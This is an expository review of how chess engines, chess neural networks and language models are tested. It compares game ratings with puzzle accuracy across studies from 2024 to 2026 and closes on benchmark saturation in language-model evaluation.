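Results against weak opponents can also differ from results against strong ones. In the tenth season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish lost no games but missed the final because it drew too often with lower-rated engines. Changing the rules slightly may change the ranking as well. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists an engine called Reckless 8 points ahead of Stockfish 18 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. Stockfish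 leads by 7 at Chess324, a related variant. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the two engines may be equally good.

Testing against a variety of opponents makes a sequential test harder to run. In the forum thread *SPRT when not used for self testing*, Andrew Grant, who wrote the engine Ethereal, imagined opponents that were on average 50 Elo stronger. A change passes a test with hypotheses of −50 and −45 Elo, so the programmer raises the hypotheses to −45 and −40 for the next change. If the first change was really worth 30 Elo, the next can make the engine slightly worse and still pass. Playing against the current version avoids this problem because the expected difference is always zero when nothing has changed.

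A rating also doesn't show why an engine has improved or what it still does badly. In late 2025, Stockfish gained more than 10 Elo between two of its regular progress tests. Jouni Uski wrote in the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* that "nobody knows" where the gain came from and that Stockfish's development was "pure trial and error". The comment was more a joke than a finding, but a match score doesn't identify the source of a gain.

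### What test positions are still for

*Proper Engine Testing* tells programmers not to measure an engine's strength until it passes a *perft* suite, which checks that it follows the rules. Perft counts every legal sequence of moves from a position to a given depth, and the programmer compares the total with a known correct one. A mistake in castling, for example, gives the wrong total. The correct answers are certain, and the suite tests exactly what the programmer wants to know.

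Stockfish's developers use another fixed set of positions, which has no right answers. The command "bench" makes the engine search them and prints the number of positions it examined, which was 2,676,789 after Dubslow's patch. This number identifies the version. It should stay the same when a programmer has only tidied up the code, because a different number means that the engine's search has changed.

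The same command measures speed. If a simple change only makes the engine faster, the developers may accept it based on this measurement, without any games. They have found that a 1% increase in speed is worth about 2.1 Elo in short games and 1.4 in long ones. Speed is a much safer guide here because the search stays exactly the same, whereas the programmers misled by solution times were also changing what the engine searched.

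Test positions can also reveal missing knowledge that barely affects game results. *Tablebases* are databases that give the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Over 50,000 games, access to six-piece tablebases added 1.3 Elo to Stockfish 17.1, with an error margin of 1.5, so there may have been no gain at all. But Stockfish doesn't necessarily play every endgame perfectly. In a 2019 cup final, an earlier version lost to Leela Chess Zero after a blunder in a seven-piece position that the tablebases give as a draw. Testers can look for such errors directly with a suite drawn from tablebases, whose answer key has none of the disputed moves found in the older suites.

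Strong engines also miss some short checkmates because of the way they prune. Stockfish skips more than 90% of the possible moves, according to its developers. Changing the search to find every such mate would probably make the engine weaker.

Other failures have led to useful changes. Dubslow's patch came out of work on why the search sometimes grew out of control or got stuck in endgames. Stockfish 19 dropped its second, smaller neural network, and according to its release notes, this made the engine stronger in positions that the small network had handled badly.

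A single position can test for a rare fault far more efficiently than games can. A bug that lost an engine half a point in one game out of 2,000 would lower its rating by about 0.17 Elo. Even with paired openings, a match would need about four million games before that loss was twice its standard error. A programmer who has saved one position where the bug occurs can check in seconds whether a fix has worked.

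## Puzzle accuracy and playing strength in neural networks, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who train neural networks to play chess without search usually report both a rating from games and a score on test positions. The positions are mostly puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website.

A player without search chooses a move without trying out lines of play. It can use a *policy network*, which gives each legal move a probability, and make the most probable move. Or it can use a *value network*, which estimates the chances of winning from a position, to evaluate the position after each legal move and pick the move that leaves the opponent with the worst chances. Leela Chess Zero's network has both outputs, which normally guide a search, but either can be used alone to choose moves.

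Lichess takes its puzzles from real games and rates their difficulty by how often people solve them. Each puzzle has one clearly winning line, and *puzzle accuracy* is the share of puzzles in which a player finds every move of that line. Puzzles seem to demand the calculation that these networks lack, so a high score is impressive. They also give precise results with little computation and no opponent. The margin of error is about 0.15 percentage points for 100,000 puzzles, while 1,000 games between equal players leave a margin of about 18 Elo.

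### One network, two ratings

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

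In fast games on Lichess, this network earned a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. If both ratings were on one scale, a player at 2895 would score 97% against a player at 2299.

In a tournament where both played the same opponents, the version of Stockfish that had supplied the training estimates finished 412 points ahead of the network. Stockfish was rated 2713 against programs on Lichess, so comparing that rating with the network's 2895 would wrongly suggest that the network was stronger.

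Ruoss and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the gap. People on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network had trouble finishing won games. When several moves looked like certain wins, it could switch from one plan to another until it drew or even lost. The researchers had to add a rule that let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. Puzzles barely test the ability to finish a won game, because they end when the winning line does.

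Another experiment shows how much a rating can depend on the opponents. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) had one of Leela's policy networks play on Lichess without search, against programs only. It was rated 2306 in the fastest games, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in slower games, each ±45. The network makes a single pass per move and plays no better with more time, so most of the difference must come from the opponents it met.

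For this reason, Miłosz and colleagues, whose puzzle-training experiment appears below, avoid calling their network a grandmaster. They base their conclusions on comparisons with the network they started from, tested against the same pool of opponents.

### Larger networks do better at both

Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks alongside several others, including those of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. The ratings below come from the researchers' own tournament.

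| Player | Search | Rating | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Leela, policy network | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
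| AlphaZero | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

These 11 players make 55 pairs, and in 51 of them the player with the higher rating also solved more puzzles. Puzzle accuracy alone could therefore rank these players well without any games. Among the three transformers, which differ mainly in size, each larger model has a higher rating and solves more puzzles.

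The exceptions are large, though. Leela's policy network and the smallest transformer solved almost the same share of puzzles, but Leela's was 267 points stronger. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) reported a pair in which the network that solved fewer puzzles had the higher rating. Their network with 6 million parameters solved 65.3% of the puzzles and was rated 2105, while the smallest of the DeepMind transformers solved 85.5% in their comparison and was rated 2007.

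In both exceptions, the network that did worse on puzzles was a policy network, while the other evaluated each legal move separately. Evaluating each move seems to help more with puzzles than with games. When Monroe and Chalmers tried their largest network both ways, evaluating every move cut its puzzle failure rate from 6.5% to 2.4% but added only 38 Elo.

Better designs can also raise both rating and puzzle accuracy. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that adjusts how it relates squares to one another according to the position on the board. This improved both measures compared with simpler methods, and the new design added over 100 Elo to Leela playing with search. A larger or better-designed network tends to improve in every kind of position, as an older engine does with a faster processor.

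### A network trained on puzzles

Miłosz and colleagues started from a released Leela network of this design, with about 191 million parameters and a rating of 2374 without search. The network was trained on games that Leela played against itself with search. Its policy output was trained to predict how often the search would visit each move, which isn't quite the same as finding the best move for a player without search.

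They mainly wanted to improve the network by having it play itself without search and learn from the results. Each run lasted 2,000 training steps, and each step used one move from each of 1,024 simultaneous games, for a total of about two million moves. As a control, they trained another copy for 2,000 steps on puzzle solutions from the Lichess database, leaving out the puzzles in their two main test sets.

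One test set had 100,000 puzzles chosen at random and the other had 20,000 with difficulty ratings of 2400 or more. To measure strength, the researchers ran 200 games between each pair of networks and another 1,000 between each network and the original. They used paired, slightly unbalanced openings, as Fishtest does.

The control is the network that lost 258 points, with a margin of error of 9, while getting better at puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80% on the random set of new puzzles, which nearly halved its failures, and from 60.01% to 67.95% on the hard set. Both gains were around three times the best that any self-play run achieved. Against the original network, however, it won only 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730.

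The table compares this result with the eight self-play runs. Some runs rewarded the network for spreading probability over many moves, and others used an anchor, which is a penalty for drifting from the original network's probabilities. The forward anchor mainly penalises giving a low probability to a move that had a high probability in the original network, and the reverse anchor mainly penalises giving a high probability to a move that had a low one. In the "adaptive" runs, the network chose its moves less randomly once its evaluation indicated that the game was decided.

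| Training | Randomness in self-play | Puzzle accuracy | Change in rating | Score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | adaptive | 94.06% | +9.8 | 50.2% |
| Self-play only | fixed | 94.04% | −0.5 | 52.8% |
| Bonus for variety | adaptive | 94.90% | −5.8 | 49.3% |
| Bonus for variety | fixed | 94.00% | +6.6 | 51.2% |
| Reverse anchor | adaptive | 94.83% | +16.2 | 54.5% |
| Reverse anchor | fixed | 94.78% | +9.6 | 51.0% |
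| Forward anchor | adaptive | 94.87% | +11.7 | 51.9% |
| Forward anchor | fixed | 94.72% | +16.6 | 52.0% |
| Puzzle solutions | none | 96.80% | −258.0 | 22.0% |

The self-play run with the best puzzle score, 94.90%, gained no measurable strength. The run with a reverse anchor and the same kind of randomness solved almost the same share of puzzles but finished 22 points higher in playing strength, a difference too large to attribute to chance in the games.

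All four anchored runs gained about one percentage point in puzzle accuracy and 10 to 17 Elo in playing strength. The Elo gains have margins of error of about 8 points, and Miłosz and colleagues warn that the largest is probably inflated because it is the highest of many results. They chose the strength of each bonus or penalty by puzzle accuracy on a separate set, not by game results.

Miłosz and colleagues conclude that puzzle accuracy and playing strength vary independently across the eight self-play runs, but their evidence is weak. The correlation in their figures is about 0.2, and the ratings span only 22 points, so chance could easily hide a modest relationship. The control is much stronger evidence that the two measures can diverge.

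In a more extreme self-play run, with a very large bonus for variety, the network solved 83.1% of the separate set of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 93.5% for the original. It lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original, and its rating dropped by 576 points. Both measures fell, so the drop in puzzle accuracy was a warning, but someone who saw only the 83.1% might think the network was just slightly weaker.

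### Memorised answers and the wrong positions

Memorised answers may explain Bobby's high score on the published Bratko-Kopec positions, but they can't explain the control's result, because the control also improved on new puzzles.

Miłosz and colleagues blame a mismatch between the positions in the training data and those that the network reaches in its own games. Suppose c(s) is the average number of points that the network's choice of move costs it in position s. Training on puzzles reduces the average cost over puzzle positions,

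C(puzzles) = Σ P(s in a puzzle) × c(s)

but results in games depend on

C(games) = Σ P(s in a game) × c(s)

New puzzles from the same database give a good estimate of the first sum, no matter how many the tester uses. If the network behaves differently in ordinary positions, these puzzles provide almost no information about the second sum. To estimate it, the tester needs positions from ordinary games or the games themselves.

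The probabilities in the second sum also depend on the network, because its moves help determine which positions come next. One strange sacrifice can lead to a position unlike any it trained on, where another mistake is more likely. A puzzle supplies the position, so the solver's earlier mistakes don't affect which position it faces.

The increase in mistakes could have been small. Scoring 22% instead of 50% means losing an extra 0.28 points per game. If each blunder loses half a point and a game lasts 40 moves, that is 0.56 extra blunders per game, or about one every 70 moves. The original network had chosen a wrong move in 3.0% of the individual puzzle positions, and the control failed about half as many puzzles. A rise of about 1.4 percentage points in the control's blunder rate in ordinary positions, roughly equal to the fall in its puzzle error rate, would therefore explain the entire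 loss. Miłosz and colleagues did not report the control's error rate in ordinary positions, which would be the most direct check of their explanation.

Puzzle training could plausibly have this effect. Every training example has a winning move, so a network that learns only from such examples gets very little practice at positions where the tempting sacrifice fails and the best move only keeps the game level. Lai's pruning bug also raised the number of solved positions but weakened ordinary play, though it did not involve training.

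### Forgetting, and the limits of one experiment

The network may have forgotten some of what it had learned earlier. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on a narrow set of new examples, because the same parameters support many skills and nothing in the new training preserves the old ones. If that happened here, the puzzles could have done damage without teaching the network bad habits, and equally narrow training on rook endgames might have done as much.

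The two self-play runs without an anchor are some evidence against the idea that any training without one weakens a network. Nothing kept these networks close to the original, and their probabilities changed drastically. At the start of a game, a single sequence of four half-moves came to carry 99.9% of the probability, whereas the original spread 95% of its probability over about 22,000 sequences. Yet neither network became measurably weaker. Both had trained on positions from their own games, which is the right choice if Miłosz and colleagues' account is correct.

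This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of positions, because the self-play networks also learned from a different signal. They adjusted their moves according to how the expected result changed, while the control learned to reproduce a given answer. And even a drastic change in move probabilities may not change the most probable move, which is the one played in the rated games, in most positions.

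A cleaner experiment would train one copy of the network on puzzle solutions and another on the same number of ordinary positions, both with the best move supplied. If only the first copy became weaker, the likely cause would be that the puzzle positions were narrow or misleading. A third copy could train on a mixture of the two, or on puzzles while being kept close to the original network. If training on the mixture produced the same puzzle gains without the loss of playing strength, the problem would be easy to avoid, whichever explanation is right.

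All the results come from one original network, with one run per setting. The self-play runs differ by only a few points, so chance in training could well change their order. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the loss of 258 points, which is more than ten times the spread among the eight runs. But a different network, or the same one with less puzzle training, might lose much less. The control also played without search, and search might have caught some of its blunders.

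### Winning moves that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues' study of a smaller Leela network suggests why playing well and solving puzzles might conflict. The network processes a position in 15 layers, each revising the previous layer's output. The researchers passed each intermediate layer's output through the network's final move-choosing stage to see which move the network would have played at that point.

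In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice in some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*, though this differs from the forgetting of old skills during training. They collected 8,648 difficult examples in which the network would have played the rest of the line correctly. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Nearly half were checkmates.

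The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference caused the forgetting, the researchers adjusted the numbers inside the network, just before the final layer, so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of move. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With one version of the adjustment, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

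Making a network less cautious can raise its puzzle accuracy without teaching it any more chess. Sandmann and colleagues describe puzzles as "adversarial by construction" because the winning move often goes against habits that work in ordinary positions. Puzzle training may have weakened the same caution in the control network of Miłosz and colleagues, but nobody has looked inside it to check.

The last layer also seems to do far more good than harm. When Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament in which each layer played its preferred moves, the second-to-last layer was rated 1670 and the complete network 2268. Some of that gap may arise because the earlier layer's output was never meant to choose moves directly. Puzzle accuracy rose along with playing strength from layer to layer, even though the last layer discarded many correct solutions.

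The self-play runs made smaller changes of this kind. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the original network chose the wrong move, it had ranked the right move second. The version trained with a forward anchor and adaptive randomness solved 1,405 puzzles that the original had failed, and failed 383 that the original had solved. Most of these changes came from swapping the order of two moves that had been close in probability. The new version did not find the right move in any of the 390 positions where the original had given it a probability below 5%.

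In Sandmann and colleagues' tests, Leela eventually found many of the dropped moves through search, but it needed more search with the final layer's probabilities than with those of the layer before. The final layer's probabilities worked better on puzzles that the network already solved.

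## Language models at the chessboard, 2023 to 2026

Leela's networks receive the board as numbers, and the program around them allows only legal moves. A general language model such as GPT or Gemini reads the position as text and writes its move as text, so it can answer with an illegal move, such as a bishop jumping over a pawn. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) credits Nicholas Carlini with discovering in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo could play chess if it received the earlier moves in standard game notation.

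To play a whole game, a language model has to work out where the pieces are and choose a legal move dozens of times. An illegal move can lose the game, just as a blunder can.

### Losing track of the board

A tester can give the model either the position, in the one-line code that test suites use, or only the moves so far. The moves determine the position exactly, so the tester can check whether the model has kept track of it. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes earlier benchmarks of this skill, including one in which the model writes out the final position after a list of moves.

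Liu and colleagues tried both methods on the same 1,000 positions from games between language models, with and without a list of the legal moves. The table gives the percentage of answers that were legal. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Position and list of legal moves | Position only | Earlier moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 99.6 | 98.0 | 86.9 |
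| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | yes | 99.8 | 90.7 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 99.4 | 85.5 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 100.0 | 82.5 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 97.5 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 99.6 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | no | 89.8 | 64.2 | 75.3 |

The reasoning models did better when given the position, but two of them fell below 50% when given only the moves. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao were trying to reconstruct the board, which became very difficult in long games. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly seemed to guess a continuation from the last move, and their guesses were legal more than 70% of the time. A legal answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has tracked where the pieces are.

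An illegal answer doesn't prove that a model lacks competence at chess, because the answer may just be badly formatted. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts unreadable answers as illegal moves. Claude Opus wrote 14.4% of its answers in invalid notation, compared with 0.07% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning.

The penalty for illegal moves can matter as much as their frequency. Qwen3-235B gave an illegal answer 10.2% of the time even when given a list of legal moves. If one illegal answer lost the game, its chance of lasting 40 moves would be about 1%. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test in Chinese chess, makes a model forfeit only after three illegal moves in one turn. Under that rule, the chance would be about 96% if each attempt were independent, but probably lower in practice, since a model that has misread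 the board is likely to misread it again.

### ChessArena's tasks and games

ChessArena ran over 800 games between 13 language models and two simple opponents. One opponent picks legal moves at random. The other, Maia-1100, imitates human amateurs and is rated about 1600 on Lichess. Most of the models received a list of legal moves because they could not play effectively without one.

Liu and colleagues also set three tasks. In the rules task, the model names the piece on a given square and lists its legal moves. In the move task, it chooses a move, and Stockfish compares the winning chances after that move with the average over all legal moves. A score of +20% means the chances were a fifth better than average, and an illegal move counts as −100%. The puzzle task measures accuracy on 1,008 Lichess puzzles.

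| Player | Legal moves found in the rules task | Move task | Puzzles solved | Rating from games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | not tested | +107.6% | 74.6% | 2220 |
| o3 (no list of legal moves) | 98.5% | +80.2% | 55.6% | 1948 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | +46.5% | 14.0% | 1819 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 50.1% | +41.1% | 10.5% | 1776 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.1% | +20.5% | 7.2% | 1686 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.3% | +25.6% | 7.2% | 1654 |
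| Random player | not tested | −1.1% | 0.7% | 1524 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | +29.0% | 9.1% | 1483 |

The ratings are meaningful only within this pool, where a player that moves at random is rated 1524. The typical error is 50 to 93 points, so several players next to each other in the table may be equally strong.

Puzzle scores and move-task scores each put 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as the games. The main exception is Qwen3-235B, which beat GPT-4.1 on both tasks but has a rating 203 points lower. Its lead on the puzzles could be luck. According to Liu and colleagues, models that ranked below the random player did so mostly because they forfeited games. On the move task, an illegal answer counts as one very bad move among a thousand, so Qwen3-235B's other moves could make up for it.

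Qwen3-235B's weakness does show in the rules task, where it found only about half of the legal moves. But Qwen3-8B-Chess did no better on this task, even though its rating is almost 300 points higher. Models were given the legal moves during games, so a model could play well without being able to find them itself.

Liu and colleagues made Qwen3-8B-Chess by training a small general model on chess discussions and on games from ChessArena, then rewarding it for moves that Stockfish rated highly. The share of its moves among Stockfish's top three rose from 13.4% to 40.2%, and its rating rose by 441 points. Training for better single moves coincided with better play here, unlike in the experiment that trained a Leela network on puzzles. The training positions came from games, which may have helped. But the original model was weaker than the random player, so almost any sensible chess training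 might have improved it.

### High puzzle scores from a very small model

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested whether puzzle scores support the claim that some chess-trained language models understand the game. Tang trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, on 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves, nearly all from Lichess puzzles. KinGPT chose the right move in 84.6% of the positions from 300 checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on games, puzzles and chess websites, scored 27.9%.

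Tang also varied the prompts but kept the same positions. One version included the number of moves to checkmate. Another gave the model ten tries and counted a position as solved if any was right. A third also allowed ten tries, but an engine rejected wrong moves and listed the legal alternatives. The table shows the percentage of positions solved.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told the distance to mate | Ten tries | Ten tries with feedback |
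|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 12.1 |
| RedPajama 3B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| ChessGPT-Base | 27.9 | 30.5 | 58.7 | 33.8 |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 21.3 | 25.8 | 38.0 | 29.6 |

ChessGPT's developers had reported that the model's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt included the evaluation. Tang tested the same base model on different puzzles and found a gain of only 2.6 percentage points. The sentence giving the evaluation also had an inconsistent effect on the share of legal answers, which fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama but rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA.

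The gains from feedback are less impressive than they look. If a position has 35 legal moves and one is right, ten different random choices will include it 29% of the time. RedPajama did worse than that, even with the legal moves in its prompt.

Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's training data, so it had not memorised the answers. Tang attributes KinGPT's success to pattern-matching. The result shows that a high puzzle score requires very little general ability, but not how ChessGPT solves its puzzles. Tang reported no full games by KinGPT, so its playing strength is unknown.

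Another version of KinGPT, which learned only from Stockfish's games, found 2.2% of the best moves. It had about 244 times fewer positions to learn from, so its result doesn't necessarily show that positions from games are poor preparation for puzzles.

A better prompt can also raise a puzzle score without a clear effect on play. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, automatic changes to the instructions and examples raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's puzzle accuracy from 26.3% to 33.9%. The model also played Stockfish three times from each of ten starting positions, for up to ten moves per game. Its average loss per move fell from 56 to 53 hundredths of a pawn, a change that chance could easily explain.

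Two weaker models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 27B, also had no significant change in their average loss. But a few disastrous moves pushed those averages into the thousands. The median loss fell from 47 to 33 for DeepSeek and from 71 to 48 for Qwen. With the new prompts, Stockfish checkmated the two models in 15 of 60 games, down from 23. This drop could also be luck, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

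### Thirty-two games against eight engines

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested QUEEN, which connects a Leela network to a small language model so that it can explain its moves. They preferred full games to best-move accuracy because games are closer to how people would use a chess model and give a more robust result than a fixed set of positions. Each model played four games against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865 on the Lichess scale.

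They also tested the models on 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 positions from ordinary human games. The last three columns give the percentage of positions in which the model made no mistake, where a mistake is a move that lowers the expected score by at least 10 percentage points.

| Model | Rating | Whole line, puzzles | First move, puzzles | First move, ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 68.8 | 91.6 | 97.1 |
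| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 66.9 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 65.1 | 81.9 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 35.6 | 53.5 | 73.6 |
| C1-4B | lost every game | not tested | 43.2 | 38.8 |

All the measures rank the models in the same order, but the size of the gaps varies by measure. On whole puzzle lines, QUEEN leads Gemini by 1.9 points, which could be chance, yet its rating is 496 points higher. The models had to write out the whole line in advance, including the opponent's replies. After a sound first move, Gemini completed the line without a mistake 81% of the time and QUEEN 75%. Working out a full line in advance matters less in a game, where a player can think again after each reply.

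First moves in ordinary positions match the ratings much better. At these rates, QUEEN would make about 1.2 mistakes in 40 moves, Gemini about 4.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5.3.

Thirty-two games leave a rating quite uncertain. If p is a player's expected score in each game and there are no draws, the standard error is

SE = (400 / ln 10) / √Σ p(1 − p)

An even game adds 0.25 to the sum. QUEEN's games against the weakest engine add only about 0.015 each, because a player rated 2697 should score 98% against it, and another win provides almost no new information about the rating. The sum over all 32 games is about 4.4, the same as about 18 even games. The standard error is 174/√4.4, or 83 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 160 points either way. Draws would reduce that margin, to about 115 points if they halved the variance.

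QUEEN's lead over Gemini is about four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. Gemini's 130-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is only about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Raising that to two would take about 128 games per model, and Sol's games often cost more than $15 each. Chance could also explain why QUEEN's rating dropped from 2539 to 2434 between two rounds of training.

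C1-4B, a language model trained on puzzles, lost all 32 games. The rating formula has no finite answer for a player who scores no points, so the model's listed rating of 514 is not a real estimate. A player rated 1800 would have about a 5% chance of losing every game to the same opponents. The losses rule out strong play but don't show whether the model plays like a beginner or a decent club player.

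These error margins also leave out differences between rating scales. *ChessBench* (2026), the AI model Claude's analysis of a public leaderboard, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, more than 1,000 points below the other figure. Claude attributed the leaderboard's low ratings to illegal moves, which may well contribute but don't explain the order of the models. At most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games and at most 19% of Gemini's contained an illegal move, yet GPT-5.4 is rated 120 points lower.

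### Game Arena and Epoch's puzzles

Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena in August 2025 with a knockout tournament between eight language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. A knockout has few games, so the official ranking is based on games between every pair of models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred games per pair, but Chessdom reported more than 40 per pair for the first ranking.

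*Game Arena* (2026) describes a format in which each pair of models plays 40 games. A model receives the position and the earlier moves but no list of legal moves, and it loses if its move is still illegal after a set number of retries. For two equal models, 40 games without draws leave a standard error of about 55 Elo in the estimated rating difference, though results against other models help make each rating more precise. A separate mode starts games from set openings, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a few familiar ones.

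*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes an announcement from Game Arena's launch, which conceded that the models played "not very well atm". The models soon improved. *Can LLMs Play Chess?* (Saplin, September 2025) reported that GPT-5 could beat an average player on Chess.com. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's chess leaderboard, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026).

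Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 unpublished positions, each with a single best move. A program generates them by playing six random moves for each side and then letting Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It keeps positions where Stockfish missed the only best move, and discards those where that move is an obvious capture. The best score was below 40% in December 2025. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model, solved 55.4% of a set of Lichess puzzles. The two figures aren't comparable, because the Lichess test supplied the legal moves and required whole solutions.

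Epoch also gave five people 20 of its puzzles each. Players rated 2400 and 2035 both got 75%, while one rated 2265 got 50%. With so few puzzles, the typical error in each score is about 10 percentage points, so these results are weak evidence of how well the test tracks human strength.

An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often used up their text allowance before answering. Epoch had counted these cases as wrong, so the scores partly measured how briefly a model could reason. In the new version of the test, a model that stops early gets a prompt to continue, and one that uses up its allowance gets a prompt to answer immediately.

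### Chess strength and general ability

*Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* uses the game because chess ability seemed the most obvious thing for better reasoning to improve. Some evidence supports this. Reasoning models led both the puzzle test and the games in ChessArena, and Liu and colleagues found that training a model on chess improved its results on tests of coding, mathematics and logic.

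Games also let a tester make the test harder by choosing a stronger opponent. *LLM Chess* (2025) argues that they reduce memorisation too, because each game develops differently. This argument is stronger for the middle of a game than for the opening, where a model may have seen the same moves thousands of times.

QUEEN is the clearest evidence against treating chess as a measure of general ability. It has about 4 billion parameters and outplays far larger models that can write software and prove theorems. Most of its chess skill comes from Leela. When the researchers replaced Leela's network with a written description of the board in an early version of QUEEN, first-move accuracy on puzzles fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. A chess rating can therefore be evidence of a model's general ability only if developers have not trained the model specially for chess, which outsiders usually can't check.

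Chess also leaves out much of what people need from an AI system. Epoch describes the game's broader significance as "low", though it thinks the puzzles plausibly test planning and spatial reasoning. Kelly points out that a chess player can see everything on the board, whereas real decisions usually involve missing information. Game Arena has therefore added poker and Werewolf, a game of deception and persuasion.

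Results from one game may not carry over to another. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra's programs did best overall but won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. The two percentages measure different things, since the ARC-AGI-3 score counts progress through a fixed set of games and the StarCraft win rate depends entirely on the opponents. McPheeters also found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against strong opponents during the hour.

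## Fixed question sets for language models

Developers mostly test language models on questions, not games. Every model gets the same questions, a program usually marks the answers, and the score is the share the model gets right.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) traces the use of fixed question sets to a method that DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted in the late 1980s. Researchers split a collection of data in two, train a program on one part and test it on the other. A translation program, for example, is tested on new sentences of the kind it will have to translate, so the test is a fair sample of the job. General language models do too many jobs for this to work, and benchmark designers began to choose questions because current models got them wrong.

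BIG-Bench Hard, for example, consists of 23 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects, on which no model had beaten the average human rater when they were chosen. The OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, used it as one of six benchmarks to score 4,576 models. Its operators stopped taking new models in March 2025 because the benchmarks did not cover the newer skills developers were working on.

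### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them, as happened to Reinfeld's puzzle book with Deep Thought. Even very hard benchmarks now saturate quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems. A model taking the test can run Python code while it works, and must submit a short program that returns the answer, which is often a whole number.

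| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

The last score is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

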